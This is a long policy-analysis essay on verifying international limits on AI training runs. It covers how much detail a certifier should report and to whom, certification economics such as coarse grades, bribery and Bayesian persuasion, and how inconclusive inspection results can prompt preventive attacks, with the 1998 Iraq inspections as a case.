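| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: states relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right cell the "dead zone", because an inspector there needs to see a lot and the host can safely show very little. Anti-satellite weapons are their main example. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban was impossible to verify, and that disclosing information through inspections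 could create an unacceptable risk. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found on a technology in this cell, and it has serious verification problems.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian systems will probably look alike, and that any sign of the difference would be deep in the code. They suggest that states regulate how they use AI instead of what they possess, even though states would then discover a violation only after the damage.

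Their forecast fits some claims much better than others. A certifier checking that the host has no program aimed at a decisive advantage would have to separate military from civilian purposes, which would put it in the dead zone. But a cap on training runs applies to both kinds, so the certifier needs to know a run's size, not its purpose, and large data centers are visible from space. Checking a cap is therefore more like counting warships, for which states seldom gave inspectors wide access, than like monitoring satellites, though an undeclared site would be harder to find than a battleship.

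The classification is also a reason for caution about nuclear precedents. States let the IAEA look closely at their reactors partly because a reactor reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow. A data center may serve banks, laboratories and the army, so an equally detailed report would harm its owner more.

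### Choosing the readers

The rival has to receive something, because it is the state that might attack. If only the rival received the detailed report, the host would have just one government to worry about, although the most dangerous one. If both states accepted inspection, each would also hold the other's report and could retaliate for a leak. But other countries would have to rely on the rival's account of the report, which an ally of the host might reasonably doubt.

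Sending the report to every party to the agreement would treat them equally but make a leak more likely. If each government had a 2% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 4% with two recipients and 33% with twenty. A host may also fear what its allies would learn. Coe and Vaynman describe how Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France was relying on Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany, and British officials feared that inspections would show the promise to be worthless.

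A third option is to send the detailed report only to states that have advanced AI programs and accept the same inspections. They can understand the technical findings, and they would learn less from the report because they already know many of the techniques. The certifier also holds their secrets, which gives them a reason to protect those of other states. But they are the inspected state's closest competitors and could make the best use of whatever they did learn. Countries outside the group would probably resent being excluded, and some of them would host data centers that the agreement needs to cover.

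The selected states would also control who else learned of a violation. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicity can weaken an agreement as well as strengthen it. Their model has a well-informed state that supports the rules, a state that may break them and a third state that doesn't know what has happened. If the third state learns of a violation, it may break the rules too, either because it feels threatened by the violator or because it concludes that cheating is common and less shameful than it had thought.

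The informed state therefore hides a violation when it can't make the violator stop and the news would lead others to cheat. Otherwise it publishes. Carnegie and Carson tested this against declassified documents on American decisions about other countries' secret nuclear weapons programs. They found that American leaders concealed what they knew when they thought a program was irreversible and likely to provoke imitators. The evidence covers one country and one set of rules, but the incentives would be similar for AI. If the United States learned from a confidential report that a state had completed an undeclared run, it might keep quiet for fear that several others would start their own.

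The other parties can anticipate that a few states might withhold bad news, which makes silence less reassuring. Carnegie and Carson note that this suspicion can gradually weaken the agreement, and they think a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organization, might help under some conditions. A certifier could send its verdict to every party and the details to only a few, so that no recipient could hide a fail. But a fail that every party saw could also prompt the imitation that the secrecy was meant to prevent.

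### What recipients know already

Confidential detail also moves from recipients to the certifier. Governments with good spies may know where to look, and a certifier that searched only declared sites would need their help. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) argues that such sharing creates risks for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors, but that effective verification depends on it. The IAEA has moved toward using outside information. According to a 2012 commentary by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the agency had by then spent two decades relying less on what its own inspectors gathered in the field.

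A state that reports a violation may expose how it found out, which can help the violator hide the next one better. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that this fear stops states from revealing what they know, and that an international organization can help if it can act on intelligence and keep it secret. In a later chapter, *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), they report that after the IAEA improved its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Other reforms also followed the 1991 Gulf War, so it is hard to know how much of the drop in suspected facilities was due to better secrecy.

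Detailed reports can expose the certifier's sources. If the certifier writes that it visited a particular warehouse on 3 May and found undeclared chips, the host may work out that someone tipped it off, and perhaps who. Making some visits at random would help, because the host could not tell whether a tip had prompted a particular visit. The report would also have to omit the reason for each visit, which removes part of the reasoning that recipients wanted to check. A host that saw the report would also learn which searches had failed. A statement that the certifier had no means of checking sites below 10 megawatts, for example, would be useful to a rival and even more useful to a state that wanted to cheat.

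Carnegie and Carson also warn that secrecy gives well-informed states a subtle influence over the organization. If most tips came from Washington, inspectors would spend most of their time investigating Washington's suspicions. Their reports could be accurate in every detail and still mainly reflect American concerns about the host.

### Two ways of sharing findings

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who visit chemical plants and sites that hold or destroy weapons, share most of the detail only with the inspected state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW sends member states the names, nationalities and ranks of proposed inspectors and asks them to accept each one. After an inspection, the team meets the plant's staff to clear up ambiguities, and the Convention requires it to hand over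 its preliminary findings in writing.

The inspected state can then comment on the final report. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-inspection activities* gives the plant at least seven working days to send its comments to the government. OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) describes the finished document as a "factual, final report", with markings that range from unclassified to highly protected.

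After a routine inspection, the convention's other members receive declarations and general reports on the results of verification, but not this report. If doubts about a plant persist, the organization's director-general takes the matter to its executive council. After a challenge inspection, which one member can request against another, all members receive the final report. The inspected state can designate information about itself as confidential. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies had pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. AI companies would probably do the same.

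The test-ban organization in Vienna works almost the other way round. It is preparing for a treaty that would ban all nuclear explosions but has not yet entered into force. It monitors for tests with a network of sensors, which *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* lists as seismic, underwater, low-frequency sound and radioactivity detectors. The treaty entitles every member to the raw recordings as well as the organization's analysis. Its protocol leaves the member states to make the final judgment about whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

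This spares the organization from accusing anyone, and a skeptical state can rerun the analysis itself. It works because the evidence reveals little besides the event. An earthquake station records how the ground moved, so a host loses few secrets when another government sees the recording. But the raw evidence from inside a data center would include power readings, chip logs and network traffic, and an expert could learn a great deal about the host's AI program from them.

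An AI certifier could use both methods. It could give all parties the evidence from outside the host's facilities, such as commercial satellite images and chip export records, and let them argue about it. For evidence from inside, it could do as the chemical inspectors do and write a factual report that the host reviews before a few states receive it. Data on a site's power use would be harder to classify, because outsiders may be able to estimate it, but a precise record could help a saboteur time an attack.

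States given the same data would not be equally able to analyze it. A government with its own AI laboratories could reanalyze a power trace in an afternoon, while a small country would have to trust the certifier's summary or a larger ally. If the certifier also refused to make a judgment, a frightened rival would judge the evidence itself, despite its stake in the result. A certifier meant to reassure that rival should probably state a conclusion, even if it also shares its data.

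### Leaks and selective quotation

A confidential report may leak, and a leaked fragment can mislead even if it is genuine. In 2012 the Associated Press publicized one document about Iran's alleged work on nuclear weapons. A Carnegie Endowment commentary accepted that there was plenty of other evidence of this work, but argued that the document could not add to that evidence because outsiders knew too little about what it was.

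A recipient could also mislead others without leaking the report. Using the reference report, a rival might announce that the certifier "cannot explain" eleven days of activity at a large data center, and leave out that the site had too few chips to break the limit in that time. The host could rebut this only by publishing the chip count, which it had agreed to share with a few states on condition that it stayed secret. An ally of the host could instead quote only the 37 sites whose records matched the chip inventory. Carnegie and Carson's model assumes that the informed state can't report a violation that never happened, because it has to show evidence, but a state that quotes selectively can mislead with real evidence.

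To reduce these dangers, the certifier could have recipients read the report in a guarded room and take no copies, though they would still remember what they had read. It could also give each state a slightly different wording, so that a leaked passage could be traced to its source. The host and the certifier could agree beforehand on a fuller passage to publish if a recipient quoted part of the report misleadingly. In the example, they might publish that the gap "was too short for a run above the threshold", which would correct the rival's claim without revealing the number of chips.

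A written report also has an advantage over letting in the rival's own inspectors, because the host can read it line by line before it leaves and so at least knows what the rival has received. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included people with an intelligence role, as Vaynman notes, and neither government could know everything the other's inspectors had noticed.

Delaying the report could further reduce the harm to the host. Chip counts and outage records lose much of their military value once the host has replaced the equipment, so it might accept the release of a full report after two years that it would refuse after two weeks. Recipients could then check whether the certifier's earlier verdicts had been sound, but the delayed report would be of little help to a rival that has to decide this month whether the host is about to pull ahead.

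## Does reporting less make states more willing to be inspected and the certifier harder to corrupt?

A host that fears what a report would reveal can refuse inspection, and its rival then learns only that it refused. Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where sellers decide whether to apply for a certificate of quality. In some of their models, a certifier can tell the public more by putting less in each certificate.

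### Why vague grades can attract more hosts

Many certifiers measure quality precisely but publish only a pass. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, explain this by the need to attract candidates. A middling candidate gains little from a certificate that shows its exact quality, but it may want one that groups it with better candidates. In their model, each candidate knows its own quality, applying costs a fixed amount, and the certifier measures without error. The public assumes that any candidate without a certificate has the average quality of all candidates without one. A candidate applies if the certificate would raise the public's estimate of its quality by more than the cost.

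Suppose "quality" means how restrained a host's AI program is, from 0 (reckless) to 1 (no cause for concern), and a rival considers every value equally likely. Inspection harms the host by 0.4 on the same scale, through disruption and lost secrets.

If the certifier reports exact values, only hosts above 0.8 apply. The rival assumes that an uninspected host is between 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 on average, so a host at 0.8 gains 0.4, just enough to cover the cost. A host at 0.7 would gain only 0.3, so it doesn't apply. If the certifier instead reports only whether a host is above 0.5, a pass raises the rival's estimate from 0.25 to 0.75. That gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost, so every host above 0.5 applies, including the one at 0.7.

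The last column of the table gives the variance that remains, which is the average squared gap between the rival's estimate and the truth.

| What the certifier reports | Who applies | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 0.083 |
| Exact values | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass/fail, with the line at 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| A pass from 0.4 to 0.8, exact values above that | Top 60% | 0.011 |

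The pass/fail verdict leaves half as much uncertainty as the exact report because it gives information about many more hosts. The mixed scheme in the last row, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honors grading, leaves even less. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best scheme is always pass/fail or honors grading, never exact grades for everyone.

Reporting exact values leaves less uncertainty than plain pass/fail when the cost of inspection, c, is below about 0.31. Exact values leave an uncertainty of 2c³/3, while pass/fail leaves 1/48 (about 0.021) at any cost up to 0.5. At a cost of 0.2, the top 60% of hosts accept inspection under exact values, and the remaining uncertainty is about 0.005.

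Whether hosts apply also depends on the rival's opinion of hosts in general. If it thinks that restrained hosts are more common than reckless ones, so that likelihood rises in a straight line as restraint goes from 0 to 1, its average estimate for an uninspected host will be 0.67. Even a perfect host could then raise the estimate by only 0.33, so at a cost of 0.4 nobody would apply for an exact report. A pass/fail verdict with a low passing line could still attract nearly everyone, because only the worst hosts would be left without a pass. A certifier that insisted on detailed reports might therefore get no applicants from a group of states with fairly good reputations.

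Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked their idea against environmental labels in rich countries. Only five of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. This pattern fits their idea, though five mandatory labels is a small sample. For example, the American government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while its mandatory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy the appliance uses.

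States choose whether to sign an arms control agreement but are bound by it afterwards, though most keep a right to withdraw. The case for vague reports is therefore strongest during negotiations and weakens once withdrawing becomes harder.

### Where states differ from sellers

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that applying costs the same whatever the certifier reports. For a state, a detailed report costs more than a verdict because of the transparency–security trade-off. In the example, however, the cost of a verdict hardly matters. If a verdict cost 0.1 and an exact report 0.4, they would leave the same uncertainty as in the table. If the exact report cost 0.2, it would leave less uncertainty than a verdict that cost nothing. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether hosts will accept the security risk of a detailed report.

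A host also loses something by letting inspectors in, and a shorter report does not reduce that loss. A host that would lose more than 0.5 just by opening its data centers would refuse inspection even if the certifier reported only pass or fail.

Another difference is that only a few states have advanced AI programs. The mathematics still applies, because the spread from 0 to 1 can describe a rival's doubts about a single host. But shoppers know roughly what a label is worth because they have seen thousands of certified products, while nobody has watched dozens of states decide whether to accept an AI inspection. A rival therefore has to guess what sort of host accepts, and the value of a pass depends on that guess.

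Unlike applicants for an eco-label, states also bargain with each other. A host might accept an inspection with a burden of 0.6 if its rival accepts one too. Reciprocity could therefore bring in hosts that stay away in the model, and it could make a detailed report acceptable to both states.

If states have different reputations, a graded scale may work better than a single pass mark. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that when the public expects more of some candidates than of others, the most informative scheme can have several coarse grades. A middling grade would help a distrusted state, but a trusted state would skip it and aim for the top grade.

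### What a refusal tells a rival

In the example, a rival assigns a 0.4 probability of being restrained to a host that refuses an exact report, and 0.25 to one that refuses a pass/fail verdict. The second refusal looks worse because more of the restrained hosts accept a pass/fail verdict.

The same effect appears if the rival cares only whether the host has broken the agreement. Suppose 200 of 1,000 hosts are violators (all figures are invented). A detailed report is so intrusive that 480 of the 800 compliant hosts refuse it, along with 180 of the violators. A refusal should then raise the rival's estimate of the chance that a host is a violator from 20% to 27%. If the certifier would report only a verdict, perhaps 80 compliant hosts and 120 violators refuse, while the other 80 violators accept and hope to escape detection. A refusal should then raise the estimate to 60%.

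Modest terms put more pressure on hosts to accept, but they also leave a compliant host worse off if it still has to refuse, for example because its main cluster also runs military systems. Coe and Vaynman's finding that a host that stays closed to inspectors may only be protecting itself applies best to intrusive inspections.

Companies can often avoid this stigma because nobody knows they applied. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, note that most scientific journals never say which papers they rejected. Companies that disliked a proposed credit rating could sometimes pay the agency a "break-up fee" not to publish it. In the paper's model, the public may still learn of a rejection by accident. A state should expect this nearly every time, because a team of foreign inspectors is hard to hide. If a host could cancel an inspection that was going badly, recipients would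 wonder whether any unfinished inspection had been cancelled for that reason. An agreement could prevent this by requiring the certifier to report on every inspection it starts.

A host might also refuse inspection because it does not know what inspectors would find. A government may not know about everything its companies have trained, and it could learn of a violation at the same moment as its rival. It could reduce this risk by privately auditing its companies first.

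### Who gains from a low bar

A certifier can be powerful when others assume the worst of anyone who refuses certification. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier without competitors may do best for itself by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. The certifier can then pass every product except the very worst, so certified products sell for about 0.5. It can charge sellers almost that much, because buyers would assume that an uncertified product is worthless. The certifier keeps nearly all of the sale price, and buyers learn almost nothing about quality.

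A certifier for national AI programs would probably have no competitors either. It would be unlikely to charge such fees, but it might want to keep many states enrolled to justify its budget, and a standard that nearly every state could meet would help it do so. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, but states able to choose among several certifiers might look for a lenient one.

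Hosts would also have reasons to ask for a verdict rather than a fuller report. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who do not know the quality of what they sell and who choose both the test and whether to disclose its result. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and a planner could make the market better informed by raising the standard. A host's preference for a pass/fail verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is informative. Recipients that agree to one should bargain hard over the standard for passing.

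A certifier might also choose not to look for new information. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) distinguishes between revealing what the seller already knows and finding out what nobody knew. In its model, a profit-seeking monopoly certifier does the first completely but limits the second, even if testing is free, because giving low-quality sellers informative tests would force it to leave high-quality sellers a larger share of the gains. States would fund a public certifier differently, so this mechanism probably doesn't carry over. But a certifier that needed each host's consent every year might still hesitate to look for things that the host's own government didn't know.

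### Smaller bribes

Vague reports may also protect the certifier from corruption. A host could offer an inspector money, or offer the organization funding, access or staff. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, model a certifier that sells certificates period after period. Customers discover the true quality of a product after they have bought it. If a certificate turns out to be false, nobody trusts the certifier again and it loses all its future income. It therefore refuses a bribe of B if

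B ≤ δπ / (1 − δ)

where π is its income per period and δ is how much it values the next period's income compared with this one's. The right side is what all its future income is worth to it today.

In one of their examples, products are worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and the upper two values are equally likely. If certificates show exact values, someone with a worthless product would pay a bribe of up to 1 for the best certificate. If a single certificate covers everything above 0, buyers value it at 0.75, so the largest possible bribe falls to 0.75. Suppose the certifier earns 0.25 per period (an invented figure). It needs a δ of at least 80% to resist bribery with exact certificates, but only 75% with the single one. A certifier with a δ of 78% would therefore accept the largest bribe for an exact certificate but refuse it for the vaguer one.

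The argument concerns the largest bribe, but a pass/fail line makes small lies near the line much more valuable. In the earlier example with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, if the report shows exact values, an inspector who reports a host at 0.49 as 0.51 gains it only 0.02. Under pass/fail, the same lie raises the rival's estimate of the host from 0.25 to 0.75, a gain of 0.5. It would also be much harder to prove than a lie about a worthless product.

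Pollrich and Wagner's result also depends on customers finding out the truth, but an undeclared training run might stay secret for years. If outsiders had only a 20% chance of discovering a false certificate, the certifier would need a δ of about 95% with exact certificates and 94% with the vague one. The chance of discovery therefore matters much more than the amount of detail, which makes almost no difference here.

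Honest mistakes make the problem worse. Pollrich and Wagner show that vague certificates give no extra protection against bribery if a bad product can receive the best certificate by mistake, because customers then can't tell an error from a bribe. They have to punish both, which leaves an honest certifier with less future income to lose by taking a bribe. In the example where a certifier misses 10% of violations, 20 of every 780 passes go to violators although nobody took a bribe. A corrupt certifier could claim that its false passes were errors of this kind.

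### Mediators who keep secrets

Another argument for reporting less comes from research on mediators, the neutral parties who help opponents reach a settlement. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) considers two states that either divide something of value or fight over it and destroy part of it. Each state is strong or weak, and only it knows which. A strong state would accept half if its opponent were strong, but would rather fight if it knew its opponent was weak.

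Suppose, using invented figures, that war destroys 20% of the value at stake and that a strong state gets 90% of what remains when it fights a weak one. The strong state then gets 72% of the original value by fighting a weak opponent and 40% by fighting an equal. It should accept a half share if it thinks the opponent is at least 69% likely to be strong.

The mediator hears from each side in private. If both are weak, it proposes an equal split. If one is strong and the other weak, it sometimes proposes a larger share for the strong state and sometimes an equal split. If both are strong, it proposes an equal split or walks away, which leads to war. A strong state that receives an equal offer can't tell which kind of opponent it faces. The mediator chooses its mix of offers so that a strong state is just willing to accept an equal split. The mediator sometimes has to walk away because weak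 states would otherwise claim to be strong.

Hörner and colleagues found that such a mediator prevents war as often as an arbitrator with the power to enforce its decisions. When war is very destructive or the states are very unsure of each other's strength, it also prevents war more often than one or two rounds of direct talks, because a weak state is more willing to admit its weakness in confidence.

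Similarly, a pass/fail verdict hides how close a host is to a cap on training runs, because any host below the cap passes. This protects the host, since a rival might press its advantage if it knew the host was far behind, or panic if it knew the host was close to the cap.

But a certifier could not copy the rest of the mediator's method. Hörner and colleagues' mediator has no information of its own, and it deliberately makes offers that leave a strong state unsure of its opponent. A certifier has inspected the host, and it would ruin its credibility by varying its verdicts to keep a rival calm. It can hide details only by following a rule that both sides know in advance, such as passing everything below the cap. Hörner and colleagues also warn that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to walking away. A certifier that walked away from an inspection on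 purpose would leave the rival with no verdict, which could be more dangerous than a failed negotiation.

### Who checks the certifier?

A bare verdict protects the host's secrets, but a recipient that sees only "pass" can't tell whether inspectors were careless, misread a log or favored the host. A finer scale would not necessarily help. Credit rating agencies grade debt on scales with many steps, and Celik and Strausz cite evidence that the way the agencies structured their ratings before the 2007–2008 financial crisis was associated with systematic mispricing of risk.

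Publishing the certifier's methods, which recipients need anyway to interpret a verdict, is a partial remedy, because outsiders can then object if the certifier changes its rules when a powerful state is about to fail. But outsiders can't tell from the published methods whether inspectors followed them at a particular data center.

A review panel could check that. A few cleared experts from several countries would pick some of the certifier's findings at random, compare them with the sealed records and tell recipients only whether the records support the verdict. If the certifier falsified its findings at 2 of the 40 declared data centers and the panel rechecked 10, the panel would have a 44% chance of exposing the certifier, assuming it recognizes a false finding when it sees one. If the certifier did the same in four reports, the chance of exposing it at least once would rise to 90%.

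The panel would play the role of the customers in Pollrich and Wagner's model, who find out the truth by using the product. If each report has a 44% chance of discovery, the certifier in the example needs a δ of about 87% to resist a bribe for a vague certificate, down from 94% at a 20% chance. A panel should therefore protect against bribery better than a switch from detailed to vague reports, and the two can be combined.

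However, the panel sees only what the certifier recorded. It would not notice a site that inspectors agreed to leave out, or sensors tampered with before the first reading. Some checks would therefore have to be return visits, which the host would find more intrusive. Each panel member is also another person who could leak the host's secrets or take a bribe, so a small panel with rotating members is probably safer than a large permanent one.

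Observers from both sides could cover part of the gap by watching the inspection. The host's observer would look for bias toward the rival, and the rival's observer for leniency. Cankaya's design does something similar with computers, since nothing leaves his evaluation environment unless the machines trusted by one side agree with those trusted by the other. Human observers are harder to control than computers, and an observer from the rival would probably also gather intelligence. The host could limit what observers learn by letting them see the procedure and the result but not the raw data. It could also ask for observers from a state that the rival trusts, instead of from the rival.

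A pass is more convincing if the rival's observer accepts it, and a fail is more convincing if the host's observer does, because each had a reason to object. Objections are much less informative, since a government could order its observer to dispute any result it disliked. The review panel could rule on each objection, and recipients would then learn the verdict and whether the objection was upheld, without seeing the evidence behind either.

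## Can an unclear verdict bring on a preventive attack?

Even an honest certifier that accepts review panels and observers will sometimes finish an inspection without knowing whether the host has complied. The rival then has only an inconclusive report to help it decide whether to attack. Waiting may give a violator time to complete its secret project, while attacking may start a war with a state that has kept its promises.

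### When attacking looks better than waiting

Suppose an attack costs the rival 30 units, including any retaliation, and always stops the host's project. If the host has broken the agreement and the rival waits, the rival loses 100 units (all figures in this model are invented). When the probability of a violation is p, waiting costs the rival 100p on average, so it prefers to attack once p exceeds 30%. This is its action threshold:

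action threshold = cost of attacking / loss from waiting while a violator finishes

The rival starts at 20%, so without a certifier it waits. Suppose a certifier inspects 1,000 hosts in this position and gives each of them one of three results.

| | Fail | Inconclusive | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 violators | 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| 800 compliant hosts | 40 (5%) | 80 (10%) | 680 (85%) |
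| Chance that a host with this result is a violator | 75% | 43% | 2.9% |

An inconclusive result raises the rival's estimate of the chance of a violation from 20% to 43%. This is above its 30% threshold for attacking, so it attacks even though it knows the host is more likely innocent than guilty. Of the 140 hosts with an inconclusive result, 80 are innocent.

In total, the rival attacks 300 hosts, 120 of them innocent, and leaves 20 violators alone. Without a certifier, it would have attacked nobody and left all 200 violators alone. The inspections reduce the rival's average loss from 20 units to 11. The harm to innocent hosts outweighs that gain if each attack on one does more than 75 units of harm, two and a half times the attacker's own loss from an attack.

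The inconclusive result is dangerous because violators receive it three times as often as compliant hosts. If both received it equally often, the rival's estimate would stay at 20% and it would wait. With these figures, the rival attacks only if violators are at least 1.7 times as likely as compliant hosts to get an inconclusive result. An inconclusive result caused by a sensor that breaks at random should therefore not alarm anyone, but one caused by a locked door might.

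### Reporting inconclusive results as passes

The certifier could announce beforehand that it will pass every host unless it finds a violation. It would then pass 80 violators and 760 compliant hosts, so the rival would put the chance that a passed host is violating at 9.5%, well below its threshold for attacking. Attacks on innocent hosts would fall from 12% of cases to 4%, but missed violators would rise from 2% to 8%.

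If the certifier merged inconclusive results with passes, the rival's average loss would rise from 11 units to 12.8, so the rival would slightly prefer to see all three results. But if an attack harms an innocent host by more than 22.5 units, the two states together do better with the merged results.

That conclusion depends on the rival's threshold, as the number of innocent hosts attacked shows.

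| The rival attacks above | No certifier | Three results | Inconclusive counted as pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 120 | 800 |
| 15% | 800 | 120 | 40 |
| 30% | 0 | 120 | 40 |
| 50% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A very frightened rival, with a threshold of 5%, would attack even after a merged pass, because 9.5% is still too high. Keeping clean passes separate would have protected 680 innocent hosts. Without a certifier, a rival with a threshold of 15% would attack every host, so any inspection prevents a great many of its attacks. A certifier would have trouble finding out a rival's threshold, because the rival might pretend it was low to win concessions, and the real threshold could move as the rival's fears grew.

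Merging would also make leaks more dangerous. If someone revealed that a particular pass was originally inconclusive, the rival's estimate for that host would rise from 9.5% to 43%.

### Hosts that obstruct

Counting inconclusive results as passes also gives violators a reason to obstruct inspections. A violator that expects to fail can refuse a visit, lose some records or argue over procedure until the inspectors give up. If all 120 violators that would have failed managed this, every violator would pass and only 40 innocent hosts would fail.

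If the certifier reported inconclusive results separately and the same 120 violators obstructed, the rival's estimate after an inconclusive result would rise to 69%. The rival would then attack, so the violators would gain nothing by obstructing.

But compliant hosts also have reasons to obstruct, since inspectors may see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Suppose no violators obstruct, but a quarter of the compliant hosts that would have passed keep inspectors away from a military site. Then 250 compliant hosts and 60 violators receive an inconclusive result, and the rival's estimate should be 19%, slightly below where it began. The same inconclusive result could therefore justify an estimate of 19% or 69%, depending on why hosts obstruct, and the rival can only guess their reasons.

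### Late and withdrawn certificates

A certifier can send an unclear signal just by being late. Suppose that ordinary delays make 10% of passes late, while 60% of other results are late because inspectors go back for a second look. On the due date, 250 of the 1,000 hosts are still waiting for their reports, and 110 of those 250 are violators. A rival that sees no report raises its estimate that the host is a violator to 44% and attacks before the report is finished.

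A withdrawn certificate is less alarming if the reason has nothing to do with the host. If the certifier discovers a fault in equipment that it used everywhere, the rival's estimate that the host is violating should return to its original 20%. But the threshold for attacking may have fallen since. If the host's project is now closer to completion, so that the rival would lose 200 units instead of 100 by waiting if the host is a violator, the threshold is 15%. In that case the rival was holding back only because of the certificate, and withdrawing it leads to an attack although nobody has found any new evidence against the host.

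### The report that prevents the most attacks

Economists have a general method for designing a report to influence someone who knows its purpose. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, explain it with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and convicts if the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses how to investigate but must report the outcome honestly.

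If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60% of all defendants. She knows what the prosecutor has done, and convicting is still the right response to the evidence.

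A host that wants to avoid an attack is in the prosecutor's position. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain from a report only if the receiver wouldn't already do what the sender wants. In the example above, the rival starts at 20% and already plans to wait, so the host should want no report.

The case for a report is stronger when the rival initially sees a 40% chance that the host is violating and would attack without a report. Out of 1,000 hosts, the certification design that is best for the host passes all 600 compliant ones and 257 of the 400 violators. After a pass, the rival puts the chance of a violation at 30%, so it waits. The certifier fails the other 143 violators, and the rival attacks only those. Attacks fall from 100% of cases to 14%, and none are on compliant hosts.

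The rival gains nothing from this arrangement, however. Its average loss is 30 units, the same as if it had attacked everyone, because the violators that pass harm it as much as the attacks it avoids would have. With a perfectly accurate report, its loss would fall to 12. A rival would therefore refuse the host's preferred design, and the two would have to bargain over how many violators may pass.

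The design also depends on knowing the rival's initial suspicion. If the rival really started at 45%, a pass would leave it at about 34%, and it would attack every host. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's initial opinion and has to choose an investigation that works even if that opinion is the least favorable one. A certifier would face the same difficulty with a foreign government, which has no reason to reveal how suspicious it is.

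Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that nobody can hide or change the outcome once the investigation is over. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* instead allows some chance that the reporting body releases whatever its political master wants. In the example where the rival starts at 40%, a 10% chance that the host secretly controls the certifier would raise the rival's estimate after a pass to 31%, high enough for it to attack.

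A real certifier could never knowingly pass a violator and keep its reputation, but it could choose how strict its tests are before it knows the results. Judging by the model, strict tests that are often inconclusive are a poor choice when the rival is currently inclined to wait.

### Evidence or cover

In the model, a report changes what the rival believes. It can also change what an attack costs. A state that attacks after an international body has criticized its target may face milder sanctions and find more allies. If an unfavorable report cut the cost of an attack from 30 units to 15, the threshold for attacking would fall to 15%, and the rival would attack even if it had learned nothing new from the report.

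Iraq was attacked in 1998 and 2003, and Iran in 2025, after inspectors reported that they couldn't give full assurance. People have blamed each report for the attack that followed, though the evidence is stronger in some cases than in others.

### Iraq, December 1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA inspected the nuclear program, and a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected the rest. In August 1998 Iraq suspended inspections, and on 31 October it also blocked monitoring of known sites. American and British forces were about to strike when Iraq promised full cooperation on 14 November. Inspectors returned three days later.

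Both bodies reported on 15 December. The IAEA wrote that Iraq had provided the "necessary level of cooperation". Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, wrote that "Iraq did not provide the full cooperation it promised on 14 November." Iraq had answered one of his 12 requests for documents, and the 64 pages it sent seemed not to contain what he wanted. It had also kept inspectors out of a party headquarters where UNSCOM had evidence of banned material. Butler acknowledged that Iraq had cooperated with most monitoring inspections, but concluded that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work or give the Council the assurances it required.

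Butler's report clearly failed Iraq on cooperation and was inconclusive on whether it had banned weapons. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan (1998) passed both reports to the Council in *Letter Dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*. He described UNSCOM's account of the previous month as "a mixed picture" and suggested three ways forward, including giving Iraq more time.

The United States and Britain attacked the next day. According to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*, they fired about 415 cruise missiles and flew 650 sorties against more than 100 targets in 70 hours.

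There is good evidence that the attack depended on the report. In November the two governments had made clear that they would strike without warning if Butler reported that Iraq was breaking its promise, as Disarmament Diplomacy noted at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Decisions Were Like Dominoes at White House* (1998) reports that General Henry Shelton, the highest-ranking American military officer, said the date had been settled "back in November", on condition that the inspectors reported another breach on 15 December. Defense Secretary William Cohen said there would be no action until the report was in. A favorable report would probably have at least postponed the strikes, as Iraq's promise had done a month earlier.

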